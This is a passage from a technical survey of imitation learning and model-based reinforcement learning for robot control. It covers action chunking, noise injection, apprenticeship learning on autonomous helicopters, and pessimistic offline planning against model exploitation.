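Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the stable system from their proof, training an ordinary neural network to minimize squared error on the expert's actions. As training continued, the network's error on held-out demonstrations fell even as it controlled the system less well. Random actions caused larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy, because the system kept damping those errors. Diffusion policies did better than the ordinary network, and policies that executed four or eight actions at a time avoided exponential growth in error.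 The simulation confirms that the problem described in the proof can arise in real training, but it used a system designed to cause that problem.

### Executing several actions at a time

Nearly all recent robot policies use *action chunking*. The policy observes the state once, predicts a sequence of actions and executes some or all of them before observing again. Observing less often can be an advantage on a stable system. While a chunk runs, the actions don't react to errors, so the system's own stability shrinks those errors.

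*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on error for learners that execute actions in chunks, meaning several predicted actions in a row. If the chunks are long enough, the execution error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. The theorem assumes that the system is stable when left alone, and that the learner's policy would stabilize some imagined version of the dynamics, which need not be accurate. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The learner must execute the chunk, since predicting ten actions and using only one gives no protection.

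Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated robot task that requires a precise insertion. The expert was a deterministic program with access to the full state, and executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, chunking failed badly. They attribute the difference to a fast low-level controller that the robot arm has and the runner lacks. The arm's actions are target positions, and the controller tracks them, which makes the system that the policy acts on stable.

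Later measurements give this explanation only partial support. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action at many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and measured whether the resulting deviation grew. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank at no more than about 6% of the points in any task, clearly grew at 3% to 31%, depending on the task, and did neither at the rest. Over the first eight steps alone, it grew at 40% to 85%. The deviation typically jumps at the start and then levels off, which matches neither the steady shrinking that the chunking theorem assumes nor exponential growth throughout the attempt. When the policy took a new observation at every step, the deviation often stopped growing but rarely shrank.

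Chunking also has benefits that have little to do with stability. A person opening a drawer may pause at the handle for several steps, and a policy given only the present state has no record of how long the pause has lasted. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. For smooth deterministic systems, they prove that a delay of $k$ steps reduces the worst-case growth from $2^H$ to $(k+1)^{H/k}$, exactly as chunks of $k$ actions do. With $H = 100$ and $k = 10$, the growth falls from about $10^{30}$ to 26 billion. The delay helps because an older observation contains less accumulated error.

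| Success rate | One action at a time | Chunking | Delayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 simulated manipulation tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

On Tool Hang, a delay alone recovers about half of the improvement. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the rest to an averaging effect, because a chunking policy learns to predict each action from several earlier observations. Such a policy reached 71.8% when they chose its delay at random at every step.

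Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute most of the benefit of chunking to policies' short memory. They trained policies on at least 200 demonstrations per task. When the demonstrations came from automated experts that reacted only to the present state, the policies generally did best executing one action at a time. The same was true with experts that did not react only to the present state, provided the policy's input included enough of the past. They suggest that Zhang and colleagues may have found the opposite on Tool Hang because they used a smaller training set. The success of chunking on real robots is therefore weak evidence that errors commonly compound exponentially there.

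### Randomizing and rounding

A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them into an action over several steps. Researchers usually justify this by noting that people do the same task in different ways, and that averaging two good actions may give a bad one. Simchowitz and colleagues show why randomness could help even when the expert is deterministic. Suppose an error $x$ becomes either $1.1x$ or $-1.1x$ at the next step, plus whatever correction the learner adds, and the learner has no information about which sign applies. A policy that chooses between the corrections $1.1x$ and $-1.1x$ with equal probability will either cancel the error permanently or increase its size to $2.2x$. After ten steps, an error remains in only one attempt out of 1,024, but that error is more than 2,600 times its original size. The policy does well on average, but its rare failures are severe,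 which makes it a questionable choice for equipment that can crash.

It is unclear whether trained diffusion policies do anything like this. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) used 28 benchmarks to test several popular explanations for the success of such policies, and rejected them. They also found that a simple policy with two refinement steps performs as well as policies based on flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models.

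Another approach is to round the actions, so that the learner again chooses from a finite list and can use the log loss. Many systems that control robots with language-model architectures do this. Rounding makes an exact match possible but adds an error that more data can't remove and that may also compound.

Cao and Xie found conditions that prevent exponential growth. The expert's runs must be stable in the sense above, and the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions must change only gradually with the state. A learner slightly off the path will then most likely choose the same action as on the path, so the error rarely affects the next action. For an expert that randomizes, a rounding error of $\varepsilon_q$ per action adds at most on the order of $H^2\varepsilon_q$ to the usual loss from limited data. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon_q = 0.001$, and ignoring constants, the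 added loss is 10 points out of 100.

How actions are rounded also matters. Dividing each control into equal intervals keeps nearby actions close together, but a code that a neural network learns from the data may not, even if it reproduces the expert's actions more accurately on average. Cao and Xie construct a stable system where such a code has a tiny average error, yet the rounded expert policy has a loss proportional to $H$, even with unlimited data.

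They also propose a remedy in which the learner fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations, runs its policy inside the model from the real starting state, and then executes the resulting actions without observing the states it reaches. This is chunking with a single chunk as long as the attempt, so it too needs a stable system. It reduces the loss from rounding to the order of $H\varepsilon_q$, or 0.1 points in the example, and no offline method of the usual kind can improve on that order in general.

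### Spreading the demonstrations

If the system is unstable without control, the remaining option is to change the data. In the example of systems A and B, a few demonstrations with $p$ away from zero would show how the expert responds to $p$. More generally, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even a smooth, deterministic clone avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilizes the system and the states it visits at each step are spread widely and smoothly enough around its path. Skilled experts seldom produce such data because they stay close to the path.

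Zhang and colleagues use *noise injection* to collect examples of the expert correcting deviations. While the expert acts, a computer adds a random disturbance to each command before the system receives it, but records the command that the expert intended. The expert then has to correct the resulting deviations, so the recordings include those corrections. Because the disturbances enter through the controls, as the learner's mistakes will, they push the system furthest in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues prove that if half of the demonstrations are disturbed and half are clean, the execution error grows only in proportion to $H$, even if the system is unstable without the expert.

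On HalfCheetah, where chunking had failed, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger, even though the researchers collected all the data in advance without running the learner's policy. Recording the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones ruined the result. The useful disturbances were sizable. In theory, the noise should be as large as the system's smoothness permits, and the experiments included disturbances of about 0.4 on controls that range from −1 to 1.

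The learning stays offline, but collecting the data requires someone to run the real system with deliberately wrong commands. Zhang and colleagues call this exploratory data collection and warn that it may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. Unlike in E3, an expert is at the controls to correct each deviation, but the expert must be able to recover from every disturbance the computer adds.

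## Learning a model of the system from the teacher's data

A learner can use enough $(s, a, s')$ triples from a recording to estimate the dynamics and predict the outcomes of actions that the expert never took. If it also has a reward, it can plan a policy of its own.

### The algorithm

Abbeel and Ng proposed their 2005 version of apprenticeship learning as a replacement for E3, which sends the learner into unfamiliar states on purpose. The designer chooses a tolerance $\alpha$, the amount by which the learner's expected return may fall short of the teacher's. The procedure then has five steps:

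1. The teacher does the task $N_T$ times. The learner records every trajectory and averages the total rewards to estimate the teacher's return.
2. The learner fits a dynamics model to all the trajectories recorded so far.
3. It computes a policy whose expected return in the model is within $\alpha/8$ of the best possible.
4. It runs this policy $k_1$ times on the real system and averages the total rewards.
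5. If that average is no more than $\alpha/2$ below the teacher's, the learner stops and keeps the policy. Otherwise it adds the new trajectories to its data and returns to step 2.

The fitting in step 2 depends on the kind of system. With a finite number of states, the model is a table of frequencies. If an action led from one state to another in 30 trials out of 100, the table's entry is 0.3. For continuous systems, Abbeel and Ng assume that

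$$s_{t+1} = F\phi(s_t) + B a_t + w_t,$$

where $\phi$ is a list of known features of the state, $w_t$ is random noise, and the learner estimates the matrices $F$ and $B$ by regression.

Engineers were already doing something similar by hand. When a controller worked in simulation but failed on the machine, they adjusted the simulator until it predicted the failure, then designed a new controller. Abbeel and Ng proved that, under certain conditions, this loop ends with a good policy.

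### How much a wrong model matters

The proof uses the Simulation Lemma, which limits how far a policy's return in a model can be from its return in the real system. Let $M$ be the real system and $\hat{M}$ the same system with its dynamics replaced by the estimated ones. The lemma measures the model's error at each state and action by the *variational distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities of each next state. For example, if the system moves left or right with equal probability and the model's probabilities are 51% and 49%, the distance is 0.01.

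Suppose that the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state-action pair in some set, and that a policy $\pi$ has a probability of at least $1-\eta$ of staying inside this set for a whole attempt on the real system. Then

$$|U_M(\pi) - U_{\hat{M}}(\pi)| \;\le\; H^2 \varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max},$$

where $U_M(\pi)$ and $U_{\hat{M}}(\pi)$ are the policy's expected returns on the real system and in the model, $H$ is the horizon, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step.

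We can prove this by running the policy in both systems at once from the same starting state, with the random draws matched as closely as possible. While both runs are in the same well-modeled state, they separate at the next step with probability at most $\varepsilon$, which adds up to at most $H\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps. The real run leaves the well-modeled set with probability at most $\eta$, so the total probability of separating is at most $H\varepsilon + \eta$. The two runs earn the same reward unless they separate, in which case their rewards differ by at most $HR_{\max}$. Multiplying this difference by the probability of separating gives the lemma. The $eH^2$ bound for behavior cloning comes from the same reasoning, with wrong actions in place of wrong predictions.

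With $H = 100$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and $\eta = 0.001$, each term is 0.1, so the model's estimate of the return is off by at most 0.2 out of a possible 100. A bound this small requires a very accurate model. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.001, the first term alone would be 10 points, and at 0.01 it would be 100 points, which makes the bound useless because the return can't exceed 100.

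The model can be very wrong about states that a policy almost never reaches and still give the right return for that policy. For example, a model fitted to hovering flights might predict badly for a helicopter that is upside down, but it can still evaluate a policy that hovers.

### Why the learner does not have to explore

The teacher's flights provide the most data about the states that the teacher visits most. With enough flights, the model is accurate for nearly everything the teacher does, so by the lemma its estimate of the teacher's return is close to the true value. Abbeel and Ng choose $N_T$ so that this estimate is very likely to be within $\alpha/8$ of that value.

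The estimate also has to stay accurate as the learner adds data from its own flights. This is straightforward for a table, because a new observation of one state-action pair changes only the entries for that pair. In the continuous case, every observation affects the same two matrices, so data from a bad test flight could make the predictions for the teacher's states less accurate.

Abbeel and Ng deal with this by assuming the worst case, in which an adversary chooses all the states and actions after the teacher's flights. By then, the true matrices already fit the data better than any seriously wrong ones, by a margin proportional to $N_T$. The true matrices also generate the later data, so wrong matrices could close this gap only if the noise happened to favor them. The probability of that falls exponentially with the size of the gap.

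The second half of the proof shows that every disappointing test supplies data that the model lacked. Suppose $\alpha = 10$ and the teacher averages 80 points. The planner could have chosen the teacher's policy, which gets about 80 points in the model, so the policy it chooses must get at least about 77 there. If that policy averages less than 75 in the real test, the model has overestimated it. With Abbeel and Ng's margins, the overestimate is at least $\alpha/8$, or 1.25 points, even after allowing for chance in the measured averages.

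By the Simulation Lemma, the model cannot overestimate a policy by this much if the policy stays among well-modeled states. The policy must therefore reach some badly modeled state-action pair with probability at least $\alpha/(16HR_{\max})$, which is 1 in 160 here. Repeated test runs will produce observations of such pairs. The model becomes accurate at each pair after a limited number of observations, and the number of pairs is finite, so the failures eventually stop.

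A continuous system has infinitely many state-action pairs, so the proof relies on counting large prediction errors instead. Their total grows little faster than the square root of the number of rounds, but each failed round adds, on average, at least a fixed number of them. If the failures continued, the total would grow at least linearly and eventually exceed that limit, so the failures must stop here too.

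This argument depends on the demonstrations. Without them, a learner that always follows its best current plan can get stuck, because its model may underestimate a good policy that nobody has tried, and the learner would never try that policy and discover the mistake. The blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* gives the extreme case of a task that requires one particular sequence of actions. A novice might memorize the sequence from a single demonstration, but the experience needed to find it by accident grows exponentially with its length. With two actions to choose from at each of 100 steps, there are about $10^{30}$ possible sequences.

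The teacher does not have to be good at the task. Abbeel and Ng note that their proof only needs the first model to be accurate for at least one good policy, and that bad demonstrations can produce such a model if they visit the right states. For learning the dynamics, the states the demonstrations cover therefore matter more than the quality of the demonstrations, though García and Fernández name quality as a limit on such methods. Quality still matters for the stopping rule, because a learner that compares itself with a poor teacher may stop too early.

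### What the theorem leaves open

Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loop ends after a polynomial number of rounds with a policy whose expected return is at most $\alpha$ below the teacher's. In each earlier round, an untested policy runs on the real system and does worse than the teacher, and the theorem does not limit the damage this can do. Abbeel and Ng assume that every attempt starts afresh, so a crash in their analysis lowers the reward but never destroys the helicopter.

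The number of failures could also be very large. For a system with $N$ states and $A$ actions, the proof limits the number of rounds to

$$\frac{32 H R_{\max}}{\alpha}\left(\log\frac{4}{\delta} + \frac{64 H^4 R_{\max}^2 N^3 A}{\alpha^2}\,\log\frac{64 H^2 R_{\max} N^3 A}{\alpha\delta}\right).$$

With 1,000 states, two actions, 100 steps, $\alpha = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about $10^{21}$ rounds, each with about 690,000 test runs. Abbeel and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had never needed more than three rounds on the real helicopter. The theorem is far too weak to explain this success, which must be due in large part to the simplicity of the model and the quality of the pilot's data.

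Abbeel and Ng base their case for safety on a remark outside the theorem, that policies that try to perform well "tend to be more benign" in practice than policies that explore. As evidence, they report that none of the many dozens of such policies they had flown ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth, the way the human pilot had before their first crash. They add that a client paying for experiments would rather each one be the best available attempt at the task.

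The observation is useful but comes from one group's helicopter, and the same group's 2006 work gives a reason for caution. The planner's first controllers were unstable on the real machine because they switched rapidly between low and high control values. Abbeel and colleagues fixed this by including a penalty for control changes in the reward. The unstable controllers were the best available according to the model and reward at the time, and were not exploring.

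The proof suggests why such policies can be dangerous. A policy fails the test only if the model overestimated its performance, so the policy must have relied on a wrong prediction somewhere. E3 keeps track of which states are unfamiliar, but the 2005 algorithm plans as if its model were right everywhere, so its policy may take the system into an unfamiliar state at full speed.

Planning adds its own errors. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* objects that the algorithm makes a "double approximation" by computing an approximate policy from an approximate model. The theorem allows for this by requiring a plan within $\alpha/8$ of the best, but there may be no way to check that for a complicated system. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues wrote that they knew of no guarantee on the quality of the plans their own method found.

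The stopping rule also uses averages, so it allows occasional crashes, as the guarantee for behavior cloning does.

### When no model in the class is right

All of this assumes that the learner's class of models includes the true dynamics, which Abbeel and colleagues concede is highly unlikely for their helicopter. Without that assumption, the first half of the proof fails. A straight line fitted to a curve tends to be closest to it where most of the data lie. As test flights accumulate, the teacher's share of the data shrinks, so the model may come to fit the teacher's states worse and the learner's better. It may then underestimate how well the teacher performs, and the loop can settle on a poor policy whose states the model predicts well.

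Ross and Bagnell (2012) addressed this problem in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their guarantee depends on how well the best model in the class can fit the data. It is "agnostic" because it does not assume that any model in the class is correct.

They first analyze the simplest approach, which is to fit a model once to a fixed set of data and plan in it. Let $\hat\pi$ be the resulting policy and $\pi'$ any policy to compare it with. For each policy $\pi$, let $c(\pi)$ be the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often $\pi$ visits the pair and how often the pair appears in the source of the data. If inverted flight in some state makes up 1% of the data and half of what a policy does, then $c$ is at least 50. When the planner finds the best policy in the model, the extra cost of $\hat\pi$ over $\pi'$ is at most

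$$\frac{c(\hat\pi) + c(\pi')}{2}\; K\, e_{\text{model}},$$

where $e_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average error on the data source. The constant $K$ plays the part of $H^2R_{\max}$ in the Simulation Lemma. This bound can't be improved in general, because Ross and Bagnell construct cases that reach it exactly.

The factor $c(\pi')$ is unavoidable, since no learner can match a policy that spends its time where there are no data. The factor $c(\hat\pi)$ is a bigger problem because it depends on a policy that is unknown until the planner has chosen it, and the choice is biased. Where data are scarce, the model may badly underestimate the cost of some states, and the planner will then favor policies that visit them. If the data come from running an existing policy, the learned policy can be arbitrarily worse than the existing one.

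Ross and Bagnell's algorithm removes this factor by taking half of each round's new data from a fixed source of useful states and actions, such as an expert's flights, and the other half from running the learner's current policy. The learner fits a model to all the data collected so far, uses the model to plan a new policy, and repeats. They call the method DAgger, after the imitation algorithm, because it also gathers data in the states that the learner reaches. But the new data here are the system's responses, so nobody has to label the right action.

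Because half of each round's data come from the current policy, the model's error on that policy's states can be at most twice its error on the round's data as a whole. The other half does the same for the expert's states. The extra cost of the best policy found, compared with $\pi'$, is then at most

$$c(\pi')\, K\, (e_{\text{best}} + e_{\text{regret}}),$$

where $e_{\text{best}}$ is the smallest error that any model in the class achieves on all the data, and $e_{\text{regret}}$ shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. This assumes again that the planning is exact.

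An engineer can also use the result to diagnose a failure. If the method doesn't find a policy nearly as good as $\pi'$, then no model in the class fits the collected data well, and the engineer needs a better class. An engineer can't diagnose a failure this way with a model fitted once to a fixed dataset, because that model can have a low error on its training data and still produce a bad policy.

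Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter whose state was described by 21 numbers. In one task, the helicopter had to hover despite random disturbances. They ran this task with no delay in the controls and with a delay that the model could not represent. In the other task, the helicopter had to fly a "nose-in funnel", circling with its nose toward the center. They compared three sources of expert or near-expert data and repeated every experiment 20 times.

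Their method found good policies with all three sources. In each hovering test, fitting to a fixed source worked with only one of the three. The 2005 algorithm improved on its first policy and then stopped improving, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of expert data after the first round. Their theory predicts this, but the test was a simulation in which the expert was a program, a setting that makes the result easier to find.

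The improved guarantee makes the method even less like learning from a fixed set of demonstrations, because the method still runs untested policies and now also needs new data from the expert's states in every round. Giving the original demonstrations half the total weight when fitting the model might serve the same purpose as the new data without more flights, but the theorem does not cover that variation.

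### Modeling a real helicopter

In the 2010 work, the first helicopter model came from 20 minutes of deliberate step inputs by the pilot. For the 2006 flips and rolls, Abbeel and colleagues used five minutes in which the pilot swept each control back and forth at different frequencies. The claim that no explicit exploration is necessary therefore applies only to the learner, since the pilot had already done some exploring.

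All of the data for those flips and rolls came from upright flight, because the sensors were less accurate upside down. The model still worked for inverted flight because it was built to predict accelerations relative to the helicopter's own body. After subtracting gravity, the forces on the helicopter hardly depend on which way up it is, so coefficients estimated in upright flight also apply when it is inverted. A model from a well-chosen class can therefore work in conditions its data doesn't cover, whereas a cloned policy would have had no examples of what to do upside down.

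The rough model was not accurate enough for more violent maneuvers. Abbeel and colleagues found errors of up to $3g$ in vertical acceleration. They attributed these errors to the 12-number description of the state, which leaves out the airflow the rotor creates. That airflow would be very hard to measure in flight.

They avoided the problem by using the fact that every attempt at a maneuver follows roughly the same path. At a given moment in the maneuver, the airflow is probably similar each time. They therefore fitted a separate model for each moment $t$ and gave the data recorded at moment $t'$ the weight

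$$\exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

with $\sigma$ typically between one and two seconds. If $\sigma$ is one second, data from half a second away have a weight of 78%, and data from two seconds away less than 2%. These corrected models are much more accurate along the path, but they have no claim to accuracy far from it.

### How the controllers came to outfly the pilot

The reward penalized the helicopter for straying from a target path, so the group needed a good target. Designing one by hand was difficult because the helicopter had to be able to fly it. For the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum with its tail toward the ground, every hand-designed path failed. A path inferred from demonstrations worked on the first attempt.

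Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, describe how to infer the trajectory a helicopter pilot intended from several recorded flights. Each flight contains mistakes, but the pilot tends to make different ones each time. Averaging the five or so demonstrations the group kept for each maneuver would not work. If the pilot flips half a second later in one recording than in another, the helicopter will at some moments be upright in one and inverted in the other, and the average orientation at those moments will match neither flight. An average path may also violate the laws of motion.

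Their method treats the intended path as an unknown sequence $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ of states and controls. Slightly simplified, it assumes that

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + \beta_t + \text{noise}, \qquad y_j = z_{\tau_j} + d_j + \text{noise}.$$

In the first equation, $f$ is the rough dynamics model and $\beta_t$ is a slowly changing correction for errors that show up consistently in the demonstrations. The second equation describes $y_j$, the $j$th reading of a demonstration. When it was taken, the pilot had reached point $\tau_j$ of the intended path and had drifted from the intended position by $d_j$.

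The algorithm starts with a guess at the timing of each demonstration. It then estimates the most likely intended path, uses this path to improve the timing, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. The group could also add the kind of advice an instructor would give a novice, such as that a flip should stay in one place or that a loop should lie in a vertical plane. The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than any the pilot had flown, even though the advice had not mentioned roundness.

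A controller then followed this path more closely than the pilot could. It planned the next two seconds of flight from the helicopter's current state and revised the plan 20 times a second. Coates and colleagues report that the computer flew better than the pilot's demonstrations in all cases, and the pilot agreed. The system could outperform the pilot because it used the demonstrations to learn how the helicopter behaves and what path the pilot intended, and a planner chose the actions instead of copying the pilot's.

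This division of labor also let the group go beyond the demonstrated maneuvers. In "chaos", which many consider the hardest aerobatic maneuver, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis. Abbeel and colleagues had the helicopter fly chaos after the pilot had demonstrated only flips in place. They rewrote the dynamics so that the planner could ignore the spin, then set the spin to 320 degrees a second. In *Parameterized maneuver learning for autonomous helicopter flight*, Tang, Singh and colleagues (2010) used multiple demonstrations to learn maneuvers with adjustable parameters. Their algorithm could then generate a large class of related paths, and the helicopter flew several of these maneuvers.

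### What happened in flight

The helicopter work followed the 2005 loop, including the return to step 2 when a flight went worse than expected. The table lists the data used to learn the model and the result for each of four tasks, the first two from 2006 and the others from 2010.

| Task | Data for the first model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and rolls | 5 minutes of control sweeps, all upright | The first model was accurate enough |
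| Funnels | The same sweeps, plus the pilot flying funnels | Two more rounds of the loop |
| An airshow of many maneuvers in sequence | 20 minutes of general flight, plus about five good demonstrations | Position error of 3.29 m, reduced to 1.75 m after adding autonomous flights |
| Landing without engine power | 10 minutes of unpowered descents, plus powered control sweeps | 25 landings without damage |

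In the airshow, data from the helicopter's own flights reduced the root-mean-square error from 3.29 to 1.75 meters. These data were not needed to avoid a crash, since the first controller had already completed the show, but the pilot's demonstrations alone had not been enough to achieve the lower error.

The unpowered landings show how a modeler can avoid some dangerous data collection. After an engine failure, a pilot can still land a helicopter by letting the descent keep the rotor turning, then using the rotor's stored energy to slow down just before touching the ground. Large control inputs are best for fitting a model, but during the descent they would use up that energy, so the pilot could not make them safely. Abbeel and colleagues collected data on those inputs in powered flight instead. Most of the equations are the same with and without power, and only the one for rotor speed needed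 data from unpowered descents.

They also chose to give the computer a slowed-down version of the pilot's best landing rather than an exact copy. The pilot was better than the computer at judging height but worse at measuring rotor speed, and therefore preferred to come in fast and convert the speed into rotor energy at the right moment. The computer could keep the rotor speed steady during the descent and needed less forward speed.

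All 25 landings were gentle, which is impressive for a maneuver that no computer had flown before. But 25 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. Abbeel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that their controllers will tolerate changes in the helicopter's mass, its engine or the air density. They rely on many successful flights and extensive simulation, and point out that people have no better assurance about a human pilot.

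The test flights also had a safeguard that is not part of the theorem. The computer's commands reached the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch on the transmitter, so the pilot could take back control by letting go.

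## Planning in a learned model without new data

The 2005 algorithm and Ross and Bagnell's 2012 method both run new policies on the real system and add the results to their data. In *offline model-based reinforcement learning*, the learner fits a dynamics model once and plans in it without collecting more data. It can test the model on held-back recordings, but those show the states the expert visited, and the learner's own plan may lead to other states. Recent work often calls the dynamics model a *world model*, particularly if it predicts camera images, and calls a simulated attempt inside it an *imagined rollout*.

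### Model exploitation

A planner compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest predicted return. The prediction may be high because the policy is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose 1,000 policies would each earn 10 points on the real system, and the model's predictions are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The policy the planner picks will have a predicted return of about 16.5, of which about 6.5 points are error. Searching a million such policies raises the predicted return to about 19.7, while the real return stays at 10.

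*Model exploitation* is the usual name for this problem. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe it as behavior that earns a high return under the inaccurate model but a lower one in reality. They write it as

$$U_M(\pi) \;\ge\; U_{\hat{M}}(\pi) - C,$$

where $M$ is the real system, $\hat{M}$ the model, and $C$ the most by which the model can overestimate the return. The Simulation Lemma keeps $C$ small for a policy that stays where the model is accurate, but maximizing the predicted return does nothing to keep the policy there.

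Without the test flights of the 2005 loop, an overestimate stays in the model until someone uses the policy. A project page from ETH Zurich reports that walking robots using policies with high predicted returns then walk unsteadily, collide with things or become unable to walk.

### Why recordings of success make it worse

Expert recordings lack mistakes and recoveries, which harms both learned models and cloned policies. Nearly every attempt in the model's training data ends well, regardless of the exact actions taken.

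*MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, includes a case in which a robot's attempt to lift a milk carton should fail. The model's video instead shows a clean grasp and a successful lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeeded.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen. If the data contain only one action for each situation, a model can predict every recorded outcome perfectly without learning how a different action would change it. To supply the missing comparisons, they altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object early, and ran the altered sequences to see which failed.

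One test used a real robot arm to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere. After training on successful demonstrations alone, the model's predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure. Adding the altered sequences to the training data reduced this to 10 of 30 for one model and 12 of 30 for another, but it required running a real robot with deliberately bad actions.

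The repair was also incomplete. On one set of simulated tasks, the share of failures that the model scored as likely successes fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run. But the model from the run with the largest drop wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31%. On another set of tasks, the models rarely scored a failure as a success, but only because they predicted failure for almost everything.

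*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that Prophet, a robot world model, produces realistic failures, such as missed grasps and stopping short of the target, even though it was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations. The model may have learned about failure during pretraining, in which case a few successful demonstrations could be enough to adapt it to a new robot.

### Two forms of pessimism

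The standard protection against model exploitation is *pessimism*, which means scoring a plan lower when the data provide little evidence about its outcome. The usual way to measure this lack of evidence is with an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same recordings from different random starting points, often with different samples of the data. The models should make similar predictions where data are plentiful but may disagree elsewhere, and the size of the disagreement serves as an uncertainty score $u(s, a)$.

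*MOPO* (2020) subtracts this score from the reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s, a) = r(s, a) - \lambda\, u(s, a),$$

where the constant $\lambda$ sets the price of uncertainty. The planner then maximizes $\tilde{r}$ instead of $r$, inside the model.

*MOReL* (2020) instead uses a cutoff to divide all state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. A known pair keeps its ordinary reward, while an unknown pair brings a penalty of $-\kappa$ and ends the plan by moving the model to an extra state called HALT, which it cannot leave.

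Suppose a delivery robot has recordings of a route worth 10 points, with a total uncertainty of 0.1. The model predicts that an untried shortcut is worth 15 points, with an uncertainty of 2. Staying put earns nothing and has no uncertainty.

| | Predicted return | Uncertainty | Score at $\lambda = 0$ | Score at $\lambda = 5$ | Score at $\lambda = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known route | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 | −10 |
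| Imagined shortcut | 15 | 2 | 15 | 5 | −385 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the planner picks the shortcut. With $\lambda = 5$, or any value between about 2.6 and 100, it picks the known route. Above 100, the penalty for even the small uncertainty of the known route exceeds the route's value, and the robot stays where it is. The ETH Zurich group also found that with too strong a penalty, their robots often stood still or made small, useless movements.

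MOReL would give the known route its full 10 points if every step on it falls below the cutoff, and would end the episode where the shortcut enters unknown territory. The designer has to choose a cutoff and a value for $\kappa$ instead of $\lambda$, and either kind of setting can be too strict or too lax.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that both methods assume a known reward. A learner that has to infer the reward from demonstrations may need to be pessimistic about the reward as well.

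### What pessimism guarantees

MOPO's guarantee assumes that the penalty is large enough to cover the model's errors. Let $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ be the average total uncertainty that a policy $\pi$ encounters per attempt in the model. Under this assumption, the model's estimate of the policy's return is off by at most $\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi)$.

The penalized return, written $\tilde{U}(\pi)$, equals the model's estimate minus $\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi)$. It therefore never exceeds the real return, and it falls short of the real return by at most $2\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi)$. If $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy with the highest penalized return, then for every other policy $\pi$,

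$$U_M(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; \tilde{U}(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; \tilde{U}(\pi) \;\ge\; U_M(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi).$$

So the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small, which roughly means any policy the data cover. In the example, the real return of the known route must lie between 9.5 and 10.5 points. The shortcut's real return could be anywhere from 5 to 25 points, and the robot gives up any extra return it might have gained there.

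This bound depends only on the uncertainty of the comparison policy, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound for planning from a fixed dataset depends on how well the data cover the learned policy.

The data must still cover the comparison policy. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) calls coverage the binding constraint in offline learning. If the data do not cover a target policy at all, no method can reliably improve toward it without further assumptions. Recordings of one expert who always does the task the same way cover little besides that expert's policy, so the guarantee is for about the expert's performance and no more. More varied recordings allow a stronger guarantee. For example, if one driver is quick through the first half of a course and another through the second, a planner may be able to combine the two halves.

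Pessimism has had mixed results in practice. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that uncertainty penalties identify the model's errors well but are less accurate at identifying distance from the data, so a penalty may rule out less than expected. This can be useful, because a model sometimes predicts correctly in states outside the dataset, and a planner can only improve on the data by using such predictions.

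### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested offline planning in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build tools in an open world. Its agent, Dreamer 4, was the first to obtain diamonds in the game after learning only from recordings. This takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the player must first make a series of tools, including wooden, stone and iron pickaxes.

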